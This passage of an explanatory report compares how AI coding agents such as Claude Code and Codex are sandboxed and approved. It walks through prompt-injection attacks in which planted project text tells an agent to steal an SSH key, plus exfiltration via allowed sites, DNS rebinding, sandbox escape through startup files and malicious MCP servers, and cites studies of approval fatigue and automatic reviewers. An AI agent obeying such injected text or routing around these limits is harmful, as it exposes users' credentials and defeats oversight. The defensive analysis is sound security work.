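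| Virtual machine | Access to the real computer, unless the attacker can break out | Whatever the user puts inside the machine |
| Separate browser profile | Use of accounts in the user's main profile | Accounts in the agent's profile, local files and local services |
| List of permitted network destinations | Sending data anywhere else | Sending data to an attacker's account on a permitted site |
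| Block on services on the same computer | Running commands through a local notebook or database tool | Any service the user exempts |

A product can enforce several of these limits with an operating-system sandbox, which applies them to the running program and to everything that program starts. The limits hold regardless of how a prompt injection has affected the model. Inspecting each command before running it is less reliable, because a command with a harmless name can start a script that does something else.

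A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Meta's Muse runs on a separate one for each user. A container is a lighter alternative that shares the host's kernel. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if a user gives the company's coding agent, Codex, full access inside a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including Codex's own credentials. Codex's cloud version avoids part of this problem by deleting configured secrets before the agent starts work.

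Trail of Bits traces the flaws it found in agentic browsers to inadequate isolation. Users can add some isolation, crudely, by giving the agent a separate browser profile, since browsers store each profile's cookies and saved passwords separately. A user can sign the agent's profile in to a shopping account but not to their bank or main email account. The agent can then do more than it could while logged out, but an injection can still misuse the shopping account.

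### Stealing a private key

Suppose a developer downloads a project and asks an agent to set it up. The project's instructions contain text from an attacker that tells the agent to find the developer's SSH key and send it to the attacker's server. The key is a file that lets its owner log in to other computers, and it is usually in a hidden folder outside any project. Assume that the agent obeys and that each limit covers everything the agent does.

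With full disk access and an open network connection, the agent reads the key and sends it.

Limiting the agent to a project folder may not protect a key stored elsewhere, because the limit often applies only to writing. The agent can then still read the key and send it to the attacker. If the limit also covers reading, the agent can't read the key, but the attacker can still get what is in the project folder, which could include passwords for a database or a cloud account.

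Adding a network limit that permits only github.com stops the agent from contacting the attacker's server. But the agent could still post the project's passwords to a GitHub account the attacker has opened, and a rule that checks only the host name would allow it. Anthropic gives github.com as an example of a permitted domain that can be used to leak data. It also warns about domain fronting, in which a program names a permitted host to the filter and a different one inside the encrypted connection.

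A network limit without a folder limit is also weak, because the agent could read the key and add a line to the file that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. That line would run outside the sandbox and could send the key anywhere. Anthropic therefore considers both limits necessary.

Another approach is to keep the real secret away from the agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can give sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of an access token. A program outside the sandbox swaps in the real token on requests to approved hosts. A hijacked agent can't steal the token because it never receives it, but it can still make requests that use the token on those hosts, so the confused deputy problem remains. This feature requires turning on an experimental setting.

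### Defaults in Claude Code and Codex

Claude Code and Codex both have sandboxes for the commands they run. The table gives the settings in Anthropic's documentation as of October 2026 and OpenAI's as of June.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's computer |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on at first | No | Yes |
| Where commands can write | The working folder and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders |
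| What commands can read | Nearly the whole disk, including credential files | Files elsewhere on the computer too |
| Network | No domains permitted at first; each new one needs approval | Off |
| Services on the same computer | Direct connections blocked | Blocked if the user has turned on destination rules |

The entry on what Codex can read comes from Quantum Zeitgeist's *How OpenAI Limits Codex to Workspace Files, No Internet Access*, which describes a post by OpenAI's engineers. According to OpenAI, users must name any paths they want to make unreadable. So the default folder limit in both products is the weaker kind, which leaves the SSH key readable. Codex's default protection against the theft is to run commands without a network connection.

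If a Codex user turns on network access and changes nothing else, commands get unrestricted access to the internet, because the feature that limits them to a list of domains is a separate setting that is off by default. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a stricter managed network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Claude Code's sandbox has a bigger gap because it covers only shell commands. Claude's built-in tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, under separate permission rules. A sandbox setting that blocks commands from reading the SSH folder therefore doesn't apply to the file-reading tool. Blocking the folder with a permission rule is better, because Claude Code applies those rules to both the tool and sandboxed commands. Users who want one boundary around everything can run all of Claude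 Code inside a container or similar enclosure.

Claude Code can run commands outside its sandbox without the user noticing. On Windows, it runs them unsandboxed unless the user installs a Linux environment. By default, it also does so if a required component is missing. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to approval. A standing rule that allows the command also approves the retry, so the user may not be asked. A stricter mode turns these retries off.

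Both companies protect certain files inside the folder where the agent can write, because a hijacked agent could otherwise edit its own settings and have more permissions the next time it started. Codex makes its configuration folder and the project's version-control data read-only. Claude Code protects a longer list, including the files that start other programs.

Blocking access to services on the user's own computer is difficult. Codex refuses a host name that points to that computer, even if the name is on the permitted list. But an attacker who controls a domain can change where its name points between the check and the connection, a trick called DNS rebinding. OpenAI says its check reduces this risk but does not eliminate it. On a Mac, a Claude Code user can permit local connections to test a web app, but this allows connections to every local service, including any that accept commands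 without a password.

None of these command sandboxes covers an agent that works through the screen or the browser. Anthropic notes that Claude controls the screen on the user's real desktop, with a permission prompt for each application. Forever Security's attack on Codex read the disk through the built-in browser. The main limits on Gemini in Chrome are its lists of permitted sites and the permission it needs to read other tabs. Neither protects a local notebook open in a tab the agent is allowed to use.

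### How carefully people approve

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most commands are harmless. OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex approves around 99% of the actions it examines, and fatigue can't explain that rate. Testing how carefully people read commands requires showing them one they should refuse.

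Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command. Through a research company, it hired 1,053 paid testers, who were told they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced one ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not cause harm if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

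The testers had none of their own files at risk in the test environment, and people may be more careful on their own computers. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were not disguised. An attacker would use a subtler command and could have the hijacked agent explain why it was needed. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace most of these prompts with an automatic check. Even so, the true rate would have to be several times higher before anyone could rely on routine prompts to stop an attack.

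The decline over a session fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The decline also means that adding prompts can make each one less useful. In June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of those rules covered a whole programming language, such as Python, and so allowed nearly anything, because a script can do whatever its user can. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

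People reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting work. Some of those rejections are surely about how to do the job rather than about safety, but they show that people read plans and form opinions about them. A plan is written in ordinary language and appears once, whereas a command may be a line of code and one of dozens that interrupt the work.

An approval prompt is most useful when it is rare and concerns something the user can judge, such as a payment to a new account. It should show the action itself, because a hijacked agent's description of it may come from the attacker. The agent must also be unable to answer the prompt, which is why 1Password put its new approval request in a window that agents can't see.

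### Letting a model approve

Both companies now let a model answer most approval requests. OpenAI introduced its automatic reviewer for Codex in April. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that users previously had to choose between frequent approvals and full access with no oversight. With the reviewer on, sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often. The reviewer examines only actions that would otherwise need approval, so anything the sandbox permits goes ahead without review. If the reviewer fails or times out, the action does not run.

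Anthropic's auto mode became the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. In the experiment with dangerous commands, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. That comparison leaves out how many safe commands each would have blocked, which matters because a check that refused everything would score 100%. One customer found that about 10% of its sessions included a refusal.

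Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products with 72 injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.8% of attacks succeeded with the automatic reviewer and 19% with full access, so the reviewer stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The Claude results are weak evidence of how much auto mode helps, because only about 0.1% of attacks succeeded without it.

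The comparison between the companies needs some caution because the attacks were optimised against an older Claude model and were not adapted to either product. The testers also used their own browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's extension. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, ran a harder test using attacks built specifically to find weaknesses in auto mode. Auto mode's classifier initially missed 12% of them, and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

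### Trusting a folder

When coding agents first open a project, they ask the broader question of whether the user trusts the folder. The answer can matter a great deal because a project can contain settings that make the agent start other programs.

Adversa AI's *TrustFall* (May 2026) describes a project that names a malicious program as an MCP server, the kind of add-on that gives an agent extra tools. The program starts as soon as the user accepts the trust prompt. It runs with all of the user's privileges and outside the command sandbox, so it can read the SSH key and send it at once. This isn't prompt injection, since the model doesn't have to read anything. Adversa AI, a security company, found the same behaviour in four tools, which differ in what they tell the user:

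| Tool | Warns about the project's MCP servers | Lists them | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

Claude Code's prompt used to warn that the project could run code this way, and it let the user trust the folder with those servers switched off. The newer version asks whether this is "a project you created or one you trust".

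Anthropic declined the report. It holds that a person who trusts a folder consents to everything in the project's configuration, so a program that starts afterwards has not crossed a security boundary. There is a reasonable case for this, since the developer chose the project and knows where it came from, which the software can't judge, and VS Code's trust prompt has worked in a similar way. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary there, but argues that the consent is not informed, because a user would think the question was about the code in the folder, not about programs that can read the rest of the disk.

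Other researchers object that the choice is hardly free. Immersive Labs' *Claude Code RCE Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a developer who declines can't use the tool, much as Forever's Weizman argued about VS Code and Claude Desktop. The same is true of CoCo Desktop, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake. It shows the trust prompt in place of the chat window and keeps the agent's features disabled until the user trusts the folder. This is safe for someone who only wants to look at the files, but anyone who wants the agent's help has to trust the folder.

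Immersive Labs also showed that Claude Code can keep trusting a folder after its contents change. In its example, the maintainer of an open-source project trusts their own project folder. Months later, a stranger proposes a change, and the maintainer switches to the stranger's version to review it. Opening Claude Code is then enough to run a program that the stranger added. Anthropic replied that trust in a folder covers whatever the user later downloads into it, including other people's versions.

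Anthropic's own experiment suggests that Claude Code's trust prompt is hard to rely on as a defence. Few testers refused a dangerous command when it was on the screen, and the trust prompt doesn't show the command at all. Users see this prompt less often than ordinary approvals, so fatigue may matter less, but even an attentive user has very little to notice. The prompt is more useful for assigning responsibility after an attack than for preventing one.

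Anthropic could easily bring back the option to trust a folder without starting its programs. Immersive Labs proposes that the tool record a fingerprint of each settings file when the user grants trust, and ask again if a file changes. The company concedes that some people would click through that prompt too.

No approval prompt appears when Claude Code runs automatically on a company's build servers, where it may examine a stranger's proposed change before any employee does. Adversa AI advises companies not to run it there on unreviewed changes. Companies can also set central rules that a project can't override, including a list of the MCP servers allowed to start. These rules take the decision away from hurried developers, but they are rare in practice, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.
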